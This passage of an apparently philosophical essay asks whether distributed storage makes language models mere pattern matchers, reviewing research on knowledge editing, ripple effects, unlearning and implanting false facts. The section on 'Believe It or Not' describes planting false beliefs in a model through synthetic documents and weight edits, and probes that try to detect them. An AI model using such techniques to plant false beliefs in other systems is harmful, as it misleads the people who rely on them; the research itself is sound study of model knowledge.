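cells. With 1,000 cells in total and 500 in each memory, they share 250, or half. With only 20 in each, they share 0.4 on average, or 2% of each memory. Real brains don't choose cells at random, but the calculation shows why sparse patterns interfere less. *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function* gives an example of when that helps: if you learn something new about your own dog, you wouldn't want to apply it to every dog.

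Mixing old examples with new ones helps artificial networks as well. In the simulations in *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, training on a second task reduced performance on the first to 0.52, no better than chance. When the researchers alternated the two tasks, the network learned the second without forgetting the first. Language models also see a mixture of topics during their main training. An engineer who later changes one fact on its own is making the kind of quick change that, on this theory, the neocortex can't make safely either.

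So the theory identifies a real difference between brains and plain networks, but it doesn't support premise 2. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items obtained from memory* describes the fast system as learning mainly by rote, storing examples from which the slow system builds a more abstract understanding. The division isn't strict, since the hippocampus also seems capable of some abstraction. But on this theory, general knowledge comes from the slow system, where memories overlap, rather than the fast one, which keeps them separate.

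### People and models on the same problems

Studdiford and Lupyan give some reason to doubt step 3, which may seem too obvious to need evidence. They wrote 433 short problems about everyday causes and effects, each with two possible answers, and gave each of 142 people 55 of them. They also tested 46 language models.

In one problem, people were asked whether a bowl of soup on the table gets warmer or colder when Ali turns on the stove. They often answered "warmer", although the stove has no effect on soup that isn't on it. In a follow-up with closely matched problems, 79% of people answered correctly when the problem was about coffee, but fewer than 1% did when the coffee was replaced with stew.

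People's mean accuracy on the main set was 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Inattention doesn't fully explain the errors. When people in a second group retried the problems they had got wrong, their performance was moderately consistent, and they wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

Similar problems were hard for the models. Gemma-4-12b, a Google model with 12 billion weights, matched people's answers best. Its preference for the right answer correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy across problem categories. But it got only 61% of the answers right, so it models people's mistakes better than their successes.

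Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the mechanism inside the models. They studied attention heads, which they call neurons. For each problem, they wrote versions that changed the relation, such as replacing "north of" with "south of", and versions that changed only the content, such as replacing a painting with a mountain. They then ran a model on the original problem while swapping in one head's activations from a changed version. They counted a head as content-sensitive if activations from a content change shifted the answer more than activations from a relation change did.

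Finally, when they switched off the attention heads most sensitive to content, the models' answers quickly became less like people's. Switching off the heads most sensitive to abstract relations had less effect than switching off heads at random. The content-sensitive heads also contributed more to the models' accuracy, so they weren't merely a source of mistakes. The models represented abstract relations, but those representations did little to make their answers resemble people's.

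Nobody can switch off comparable parts of a person's brain, so the conclusion about people rests on weaker evidence, namely that their answers resemble the models' answers. Some "errors" may also be sensible readings of an odd question. If someone mentions stew and then a stove, a listener may assume that the stew is on the stove. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous. But a reader who makes that assumption is still using the content of the problem, which is what Studdiford and Lupyan mean by pattern matching.

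Two stronger models, GPT-5.2 (0.87) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.90), scored higher than people, but their answers resembled people's less because they avoided many common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan didn't examine these models' internals, but they suspect that the models have learned abstractions better suited to the task, rather than more abstract representations in general.

Like gemma-4-12b, DeepSeek-R1 is a transformer whose knowledge is spread over its weights. The gap between 0.61 and 0.90 would be hard to explain if distributed storage alone determined how easily irrelevant content misleads a system.

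### Two ways to answer

One way to answer the parity argument is to reject step 3 and accept that people match patterns too. Studdiford and Lupyan tend toward this view, at least for everyday reasoning. They argue that it's seldom wise to ignore the details of an everyday situation, and that people often need diagrams or pen and paper for problems where ignoring the details is wise. People can also know a rule and fail to apply it. Most can explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones, yet participants in earlier work by Lupyan often mistook 798 for an odd number.

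Accepting that people are pattern matchers too preserves the inference from distributed storage to pattern matching, but it makes the label a weaker criticism. If people are pattern matchers, a pattern matcher can have beliefs, follow an argument and notice its own mistakes. The answer is also plausible only if "pattern matching" means sensitivity to the whole content of a problem. Hardly anyone would accept that people only retrieve stored text, so a critic who uses the phrase to mean that can't give this answer.

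The other way is to keep step 3 and say that people have something besides distributed storage that makes them more than pattern matchers, perhaps a body and senses, a conscious mental life, or the ability to step back from a first answer and check it. Any of these could be an important difference, and a critic could try to show that language models lack it. But the argument would then depend on that feature, so the critic would have conceded that distributed storage doesn't settle whether something is a pattern matcher.

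People differ from language models in storage because they have a fast learning system in the hippocampus, which could well explain why they take in new facts more easily. But people with severe damage to the hippocampus, who can form hardly any new memories of events, can still hold a conversation and reason about what they already know. Difficulty updating knowledge therefore does not show that someone is a mere pattern matcher.

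## Editing facts and what failed edits show

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model so that it treats a chosen statement as true. In experiments the statement is usually false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so the model is unlikely to have accepted it already. After the edit, the model may still reason from the old fact, as people often do after reading a correction. Whether it is fair to conclude that the model never had a belief to change depends on what the engineer did to it.

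Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model recalls a fact and then rewrote the weights there. Much of the later research on failed edits tests their method or a related one.

### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used causal tracing to find where a model stores a fact. This method runs one prompt through the model three times. An example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

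1. In the clean run, the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" as soon as the embedding layer produces them. The model loses track of the subject, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back one clean vector, for one token at one layer, and let the model carry on from there.

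If restoring one vector brings back much of the lost probability, that vector carried information needed for the answer. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.90 in the clean run, 0.01 in the corrupted run and 0.31 after the researchers restore one vector. The indirect effect of that vector is 0.31 − 0.01 = 0.30.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. At that token, feed-forward layers had an effect of up to 6.6 points and attention layers 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They concluded that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve the subject's properties and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

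### Writing a new fact into the weights

Meng and colleagues then tested this account by changing the weights of one feed-forward layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats part of the layer as a linear associative memory, like the one in the three-key example.

To get the subject's key, k\*, they run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random openings and average the activations at the last token. Then they search for a value, v\*, that makes the model complete the prompt with the new answer. The search includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower. Finally they change the weights so that k\* produces v\*:

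W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the desired and current outputs for k\*. C is the sum of kkᵀ over all the stored keys. Nobody has a list of the keys in a real model, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. Of all the changes to W that give exactly the right output for k\*, this one causes the smallest total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys.

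In the three-key memory, the keys were k₁ = (1, 0), k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and k₃ = (0, 1), so C has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.64), and its inverse has rows (0.82, −0.24) and (−0.24, 0.68). To edit the answer to k₁, we compute C⁻¹k₁ = (0.82, −0.24) and divide it by its overlap with k₁, which is 0.82, to get (1, −0.29). This vector's overlap with each other key is the fraction of the edit that is also added to that key's answer. For k₂ it is 0.6 − 0.29 × 0.8, or about 0.37.

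| Edit to the answer for k₁ | Spillover onto k₂ | Spillover onto k₃ |
|---|---|---|
| All three keys stored, C ignored | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only k₁ and k₂ stored, C used | 0 | not stored |
| All three keys stored, C used | 0.37 | −0.29 |

With all three keys stored, using C lowers the total squared spillover from 0.36 to 0.22, but partly by shifting the answer to k₃, which the cruder edit did not change. No edit can reduce the spillover onto both of the other keys to zero, because the three keys share two dimensions.

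More generally, the smallest possible total for an edit at key k is

1/(kᵀC⁻¹k) − 1

times the squared size of the edit. That is 0.22 for k₁ but 1 for k₂, which lies between the other two keys. If n keys crowd evenly into m dimensions, the total is n/m − 1 for every key. The formula contains only the keys, so these side effects, like interference in recall, don't depend on what the facts are about.

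### One edit after another

Crowding can also explain why an editing method looks clean at first and fails later. Suppose a layer with 10,000 dimensions holds 100,000 evenly crowded keys. The total squared spillover of one edit is then 9 times the edit's squared size, but it is spread over 99,999 other answers, so a typical answer shifts by only about 1% of the edit's size. Later layers could easily absorb that. If the shifts from different edits are unrelated, the combined shift grows with the square root of the number of edits. A typical answer shifts by about 10% of the size of one edit after 100 edits, and by about the full size of one edit after 10,000.

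Later edits damage earlier edits as well as the original facts. In the three-key memory, editing k₂ after k₁ moves the new answer to k₁ by 0.6 of the change to k₂'s answer.

This is a rough calculation for a linear memory, and a real model could do better or worse. Meng and colleagues warn that ROME changes one fact at a time and isn't meant for large-scale use. Reviewing later work, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* that Gupta and colleagues found edited models often lost unrelated facts, and that Gu and colleagues found damage to reasoning as well as recall. Superposition alone could produce gradual decay, so the decay is decent evidence for premise 1, that knowledge in language models is distributed and entangled, but it doesn't support premise 2.

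### What an edit reaches

Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, to test single edits. On 7,500 of them, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one after a ROME edit, and it did so for 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects whose old answer was still right, the model gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. When they instead trained one layer on the new statement, the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

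The edits also affected free writing. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had mistakenly done before the edit. By contrast, edits to late attention layers made the model repeat the new statement but fail on rewordings. Meng and colleagues see this as the difference between knowing a fact and saying it, because knowledge carries over to new contexts.

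The edits look like changes in knowledge by that standard, but the test covers only rewordings and similar subjects, not the consequences of the edited fact.

Some edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change what the model answers when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, so changing both answers takes two edits. Much of this comes from the method, because ROME writes the new value under the subject's key, and a prompt that starts from Seattle produces a different key. The edit could change the answer to that prompt only if the two keys happened to overlap, even in a model that can reverse facts it learns in other ways.

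Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested consequences more widely. A ripple effect is a change in one fact that follows from a change in another. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains several thousand edits with test questions. For an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, the questions check several things:

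- whether the brother now has Prince as a sibling
- whether the model can name the profession of Prince's sibling, or the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince
- whether the edit carries over to his full name, Prince Roger Nelson
- whether Tyka Nelson is still his sister and his mother is still the same person.

They counted only edits that had worked on the direct question, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before. Even so, average accuracy across models was just 38% to 66%. Edits nearly always carried over to other names for the same subject. They carried over to logical consequences much less often, especially for famous subjects, for which a model has more related facts that must change. With ROME on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

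The edits changed too little in some places, and they also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. After ROME edited a fact about a subject in GPT-2 XL, the model kept only 37.6% of the other facts it was asked about that subject, such as who Prince's mother was.

These percentages don't allow a simple ranking of methods, because each score describes a different set of edits. *RippleEdits* scores leave out every edit that fails on the direct question. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies the benchmark to models that don't write strictly from left to right, reports that 18% to 99% of edits passed this check, depending on the condition.

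Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. This worked better than any of the weight edits. For LLaMA, a model with 7 billion weights, prompting beat ROME by 29 points on average. On logical consequences for popular subjects, LLaMA scored 57.2% with the prompt and 22.0% with ROME.

With the prompt, LLaMA worked out many consequences using its existing weights. It therefore already had much of the knowledge that connects one fact to another, which the ROME edit failed to activate. This counts against the critic's original complaint that the model lacked those connections, even though imagining something is different from believing it.

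Two papers try to explain ripple effects through the geometry of the network. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines whether an edit spreads better between facts whose gradients are similar. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that unwanted effects come mainly from correlations between internal representations. Both ideas fit the small memory, where a change spreads along overlaps between keys that needn't match the logical connections between facts.

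### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They measured the success of an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

(P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

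At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Tracing had little variation left to explain, since the average score was above 96% at every layer the researchers tested except the last. But they reached the same conclusion with scores for rewordings and similar subjects. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Even on that task, the choice of layer was a much better predictor than the tracing results, and adding those results explained at most about 3 percentage points more of the variation.

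Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where activations carry a fact while the model answers, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove the model stored the fact in the edited layer. It is also weak evidence that each fact has its own record.

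### Breaking a ring

Nishi and colleagues studied how editing a fact changes a model's representations. They invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three different rings. Each fact named an entity's neighbour one to four places away, clockwise or anticlockwise, in one of the rings. A small transformer trained on these facts developed ring-shaped representations. When the researchers changed a fact with ROME, these representations became distorted and sometimes fell apart, which they call representation shattering. The model also got worse at recalling other facts and drawing inferences. The damage tended to be greater when the edit moved an entity further round the ring. The researchers found similar effects for the days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models.

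The days of the week show why such an edit is hard to accommodate. Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it gives Thursday as the day after Monday, and changes nothing else. The model still gives Monday as the day before Tuesday, and Wednesday as two days after Monday. No seven-day cycle fits all three answers. A database could store the same contradiction without affecting its other rows.

This kind of damage is evidence that the model had organised its facts into a shared structure, which counts against the sceptic's view. But the evidence comes mainly from small artificial models, and Nishi and colleagues offer shattering only as a hypothesis about why editing harms larger ones.

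### Saying and believing

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that an edit only raises the chance of one token after one prompt. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives good reasons to take that view seriously. Editing means choosing a prompt such as "Beyoncé's latest album is" and adjusting the weights until the model gives a different answer, which looks much like ordinary next-token training. The training text doesn't change while a model learns, and neither do the human ratings used later, so training never requires the model to revise its beliefs in response to new information. A few more steps of the same training may not trigger belief revision, even if the model is capable of it.

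This supports the claim that many edits don't change beliefs. It doesn't show that the model has no beliefs, since an edit could leave existing beliefs unchanged. A better test would use several editing methods on one model and measure more than its direct answer.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with Llama 3.3 70B. They measured belief depth, which covers how far an implanted fact generalises, how well it withstands challenge, and whether the model represents it like ordinary knowledge. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in three ways:

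- **Prompting.** They wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the most effective one.
- **Direct weight edits.** They used AlphaEdit, a later method that confines edits to directions the protected keys don't use, much as the vector (1, −0.75) avoids k₂ in the two-key memory.
- **Synthetic documents.** They trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

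One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generality, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly ovens wear out. To test robustness, they told the model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles. They also used another model to generate arguments against the false fact over four turns.

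Direct edits did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without producing coherent answers. Prompting worked well on the indirect tasks, but the model often stopped asserting the fact under pressure. Models trained on documents usually passed both kinds of test. Longer reasoning also didn't consistently weaken the implanted facts in another model, Qwen3-32B.

The sceptic's description fits the direct edits fairly well, but not a model that budgets for worn-out ovens. Both methods changed the same model, whose knowledge was distributed over its weights in both cases, so distributed storage can't explain why the direct edits were shallow.

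The comparison is uneven because the document method used tens of thousands of texts, while AlphaEdit received a set of short statements. The invented documents were also based on a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications, so a few of the test questions may have been close to the training text. A sceptic could say that the researchers had only raised the probability of many tokens after many prompts, but a dispositional account counts producing the right tokens after enough varied prompts as having a belief.

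*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a method between prompting and document training, in which a model is trained on documents together with a block in the prompt that states the relevant fact. This produced a stronger belief than prompting alone, but the model abandoned it when challenged over several turns. The method used 200 to 500 documents per fact, compared with 10,000 for the paper's ordinary document training, so the amount of text may account for some of the difference between the two.

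Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal representations of ordinary true and false statements. These probes usually classified implanted facts as true, whether the facts came from prompts or from training on documents. Prompted models often abandoned those facts under pressure, so being classified as true isn't enough for belief. The researchers then trained stricter probes on implanted facts, both true and false, and tested them on facts the probes hadn't seen. The stricter probes identified most of the false facts but missed the most plausible ones from document training, including three of the five invented events set before the model's training data ended. Identifying an implanted fact this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be detecting the style of the documents.

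Document training was least reliable for claims that contradict basic world knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so it would be odd to say that the model simply believed the law. In a database, the law of gravity is as easy to overwrite as a golfer's career. It was harder to overwrite in the model, which suggests that something else in the model resisted the change. That could be a network of connected beliefs, or just the huge number of training texts that give the correct law.

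### What should change after an edit

The philosopher W. V. Quine thought that beliefs form a connected web. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues cite the version he wrote with Joseph Ullian, in which any belief can be given up, but core beliefs are harder to overturn than peripheral ones. On this view, changing one belief should change related ones. Someone who learned that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also have to revise their beliefs about the Paris skyline.

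If beliefs form a web, changing one requires changing some others, which conflicts with the ideal of a perfectly clean edit. Propositional modularity allows a person to lose one belief and keep the rest, and tests of editing reward a model for leaving other facts alone. If a surgeon could make you answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, and altered nothing else, you would contradict yourself on related questions. We would attribute the contradictions to the surgery, and wouldn't conclude that you had no beliefs about Paris before it.

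It's often unclear how far a change should spread. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues ask what a model should conclude from the news that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, Canadian, or from somewhere else. It's also unclear whether a moon made of cheese would mean that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and called it rock. An edit also lacks the source and conversation that people rely on to decide how seriously to take a claim. Slocum and colleagues' documents supplied some of this context, which may be one reason they worked better.

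To get a definite right answer, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues built an artificial world in which some facts make others more likely. A person's school, for example, affects their probable occupation. They calculated what an ideal reasoner should believe after an edit:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

Suppose 80% of one school's graduates are architects and 20% are politicians, while at another school 10% are architects and 90% are politicians. If you think there is a 95% chance that Ann went to the first school and a 5% chance that she went to the second, the probability that she is an architect is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.77. If an edit swaps those two chances, that probability drops to about 0.14, and "politician" becomes the better answer.

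They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on sentences about this world and edited it with a simple rank-one form of fine-tuning. The model learned every edited fact, but when an edit should have changed the answer to a related question, it gave the new answer only 1% of the time.

This is a striking failure, but the standard the model was judged by is open to question. The calculation derives a person's occupation entirely from their school, although the training text also stated people's occupations directly. Someone who had read many times that Ann was an architect might reasonably still believe it after learning she went to a different school. The model was also incoherent before the edit. It broke basic rules of probability for "and", "or" and "not", and didn't seem to have learned what those words meant.

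Hase, Hofweber and colleagues list three possible reasons why an edit fails to spread. The editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating the various writers of its training text instead of maintaining one set of beliefs. We can't tell which from a failed edit alone, and appealing to the web of belief doesn't help, because someone could use it to blame the method for every failure.

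Comparing methods on the same model helps identify why an edit failed. LLaMA inferred many consequences from a fact in its prompt that it didn't infer after a ROME edit, which suggests the method was at fault. The model that used the inverse cube law in one task and rejected it in another is harder to diagnose, because either of the other two causes could explain the result. The small transformer had trouble with "and" and "or" before the edit, so the model was at least partly at fault.

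## Unlearning and what its difficulty shows

Unlearning removes a fact from a model, whereas editing replaces it with another. The engineer has to make sure that the model can't produce the fact, however someone asks for it, and that it keeps everything else it knew. Developers want to do this to honour requests to delete personal data, to take out copyrighted text, or to remove dangerous knowledge.

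In unlearning research, the forget set is the material to remove and the retain set is the material to keep. Ideally, the unlearned model would match one trained from scratch without the forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains that retraining a large model for comparison is too expensive, so researchers rely on indirect measures.

After unlearning, a model may still have the knowledge it was meant to lose, or it may have lost other knowledge by accident. People cite both failures as signs that language models have no separate beliefs.

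### How the methods work

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. It adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, and usually adds a term that keeps the loss on the retain set low:

L = L_retain − λ L_forget

Training lowers L, and λ sets the weight given to forgetting. The loss is a negative logarithm, so it has no upper limit. It is 2.3 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.1, and 6.9 at 0.001. The method therefore keeps lowering that probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that ended up producing random words, such as "always" repeated many times.

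Weighted gradient ascent reduces this problem by multiplying each token's loss by p^α, where p is the token's current probability. With α = 0.1, the factor is 0.99 when p is 0.9 and 0.5 when p is 0.001, so training gives more weight to tokens the model still predicts confidently.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations at one layer instead of training directly on its answers. It lowers

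L = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the activation vector at the chosen layer, h₀ is the same vector in the original model, u is a random direction, and c and α are fixed numbers. The first term makes text about the unwanted topic produce meaningless activations. The second term keeps the activations for retained text close to their original values. RMU changes weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it, so whatever later layers contributed to the knowledge is still in their weights, but those layers no longer receive a signal they can use.

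Another common method, negative preference optimisation, treats the forget set as answers that people disliked. According to *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025), researchers often prefer RMU for removing knowledge because it harms a model's general ability less.

### Knowledge that persists

A good score on an unlearning test doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped giving the answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* includes a question about the language in which an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes her books. Unlearning cut the probability of the reference answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still gave the key fact, "English", in different wording, although that would also be an easy guess. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning something in one language doesn't always remove it in others.

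In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) looked for traces of unlearned data in the activations of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They used TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. After making the models unlearn some of these authors (the forget set), they trained a linear probe to tell whether a question belonged to that set. The probe succeeded with every major unlearning method they tried.

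They then estimated how much of this information the original and unlearned models shared. A yes-or-no label carries at most 1 bit. In Llama, 0.41 bits remained after gradient ascent and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 in a model retrained without the forgotten authors. The retrained model is an important check that the probe wasn't just detecting some difference between the questions that had nothing to do with training. The amount of remaining information also correlated with how easily the removed knowledge could return, with coefficients between 0.45 and 0.71.

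The exact amounts are less reliable than the ranking. By the paper's equations, the information a method erases plus the information it leaves should equal what the original model had, so the total should be the same for every method. In the Llama results, the totals range from 0.63 to 0.89 bits.

Goel and colleagues also tested only whether a question came from the forget set, not what information the model retained about the author. A model might represent an author as familiar without retaining her birthplace, just as you can recognise the name of someone you met years ago and remember nothing else about them.

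### When a test teaches the answer

Many researchers test unlearning by training the model a little further and checking whether the knowledge returns. This can be a good measurement if they compare the result with a model that never had the knowledge. One simple measure would be

savings = 1 − (training the unlearned model needs) / (training the other model needs)

If both models need the same amount of training, savings are 0 and the test finds no trace of the knowledge. If the unlearned model needs only a tenth as much, savings are 0.9. Without the second model, a fast recovery is hard to interpret, because the unlearned model may have learned the answers during the test.

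Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that this can happen. They took Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU's fictional authors were invented, and trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of them. Its accuracy then rose significantly on questions about other authors, whom it had never encountered. It couldn't have been recovering knowledge of them, so it must have picked up regularities in how the questions and answers were written. If a model improved in the same way after unlearning, a tester might well conclude that it still had the facts it was meant to forget.

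Some tests search automatically for a prompt that brings out the removed knowledge, but such a prompt can also teach the model the answers. Feng and colleagues calculate that one of these prompts was long enough to supply the answers by itself. They also found that results changed with the format of the questions, so a test may make unlearning look more or less successful than it was.

This criticism applies less to Goel and colleagues, because a probe leaves the model unchanged and they had a retrained model for comparison. But we should discount many other reports of knowledge coming back. Even a sound test shows only that the knowledge is still available, not why. The unlearning method may have hidden it, it may depend on weights that other knowledge also needs, or the model may be able to work it out again.

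### Hidden but still stored

In a large model, nobody can check directly whether a fact is still in the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used networks small enough to check. These two-layer networks learned to recognise logical formulas made of several clauses. A clause was true when certain inputs, such as 6, 10, 11 and 15, were all on. The researchers could read the clauses from the first layer's weights.

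They used gradient ascent to stop a network from recognising one clause while it still recognised the others. The weights for the forgotten clause hardly changed. The distance between the weights before and after, on a scale where 0 means that they point the same way and 1 means that they are at right angles, was 0.000 for the neurons that detect clauses and 0.002 for the neurons that prevent false alarms. When the researchers trained the networks on the other clauses alone, the forgotten clause came back in 46% of cases, and the weights moved almost straight back towards their original values.

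When they instead trained a second network to imitate the first on data without the unwanted clause, the distance was about 1, and training on the other clauses never brought the unwanted one back. So whether the clause persisted depended on how it was removed, even though both methods stopped the network from recognising it.

A logical rule persisted in these networks, so persistence is not a sign that a system has no rules. A large language model could, however, store its facts differently.

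### Six models with different amounts of sharing

A plausible explanation for accidental loss is that knowledge of biology shares structure with other knowledge, so removing the biology should damage the rest. Earlier studies had tested this only indirectly, by varying the data or the unlearning method, whereas Wybitul and colleagues varied the model.

They trained six transformers, each with 254 million weights, on the same English Wikipedia text of about 3.7 billion tokens. Biology articles made up 3.7% of it. To separate biology from the rest, they used selective gradient masking. In each of the 16 blocks, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. During masked training, a biology article could change only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, the training program switched off the reserved parts so that the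 model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model as usual.

The researchers trained one model without masking and the others with masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. More masking separated biology further from the retained topics, with the biggest change between 40% and 60%. As a control, the researchers compared the retained topics with medicine, chemistry and earth science, which masking treated the same way. These groups also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much. The researchers suspect that articles on medicine and the other neighbouring subjects contain some biology, so masking affected them too.

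They then removed biology from every model with weighted gradient ascent, RMU, and weight divergence regularisation, which trains the model on the retained text while pushing its weights away from their starting values. None of the methods used information about which parts of the model were reserved.

The comparison used the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. By then, the probability the model gave to the correct next token in a biology article had fallen, on geometric average, to about two-thirds of its earlier value. The retain cost is how much the loss on the retained topics had risen at the same point.

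| Method | Retain cost in the most separated models | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower than without masking | The clearest case. The model without masking had the highest cost at every level of forgetting |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | Costs were very small in every model, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones |
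| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower | The models' results were close together and their margins of error overlapped |

The researchers also measured damage to the models' knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science, which none of the methods tried to protect. With weighted gradient ascent, the most separated models again lost about a quarter as much as the model without masking. With weight divergence regularisation, the models ranked in the same order as before, but the margins of error overlapped. With RMU, there was no clear order.

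Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone, because masking may also change other properties of a model. Localisation is a likely example, since the procedure was designed to concentrate a topic in a chosen set of weights. Still, the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so neither can explain the differences.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of how the models stored their knowledge from the effect of how much they knew. If they were equally good before unlearning, the difficulty would depend almost entirely on storage. They had the same design and read the same text, but the researchers say that their losses differed at the start, so they measured each model against its own starting point. They don't report how large the difference was. A model that learned biology through a small share of its weights may have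 known less biology, and so had less to forget.

The experiment still counts against using accidental loss as a measure of pattern matching. By that measure, the model without masking would be more of a pattern matcher about biology than the model with full masking, just because removing its biology did more damage. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model without masking was worse at reasoning about biology or relied more on memorised answers.

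### The same facts in different texts

The wording of the training text also affects how hard a fact is to remove. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models the same facts in different ways. One of their datasets has 862 facts about 100 invented people, for example that Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father. The other is based on the fictitious authors in the TOFU dataset.

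Unwanted facts were harder to remove if the model had seen them in three wordings and the retained facts in only one, and easier to remove if the reverse was true. Unlearning worked better overall when all the facts had three wordings than when they all had one.

Facts were also much harder to remove when they came from a paragraph that contained facts to keep. It was easier to remove all the facts in a paragraph, or a single fact that had a sentence to itself. The facts were the same in each case, so their content can't explain the difference.

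Earlier work that Wu and colleagues cite suggests that seeing a fact in several wordings helps a model learn it in a more structured way and use it when a question is phrased differently. If so, the facts that resisted removal in the first comparison were the ones the model had learned least by rote. A critic who takes resistance as a sign of pattern matching would expect the opposite. The results for paragraphs support the critic more, since they suggest that facts become linked because they appeared near each other in a text, even if they are unrelated.

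### Facts that can grow back

A model may also recover a fact by inferring it from other things it knows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, makes this a test of understanding in *Truly Part Of You* (2007). He suggests asking whether you could regenerate a piece of knowledge if someone deleted it from your mind. A program that stores "seven plus six is thirteen" as a record can't get it back until someone enters it again. But a person who forgot every proof of the Pythagorean theorem and kept the rest of their mathematics might be able to prove it again.

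By this standard, a model that recovers a deleted fact may understand the subject better than one that doesn't. But the test works only if the fact was actually deleted. If gradient ascent had only stopped the model from stating it, the model would appear to pass.

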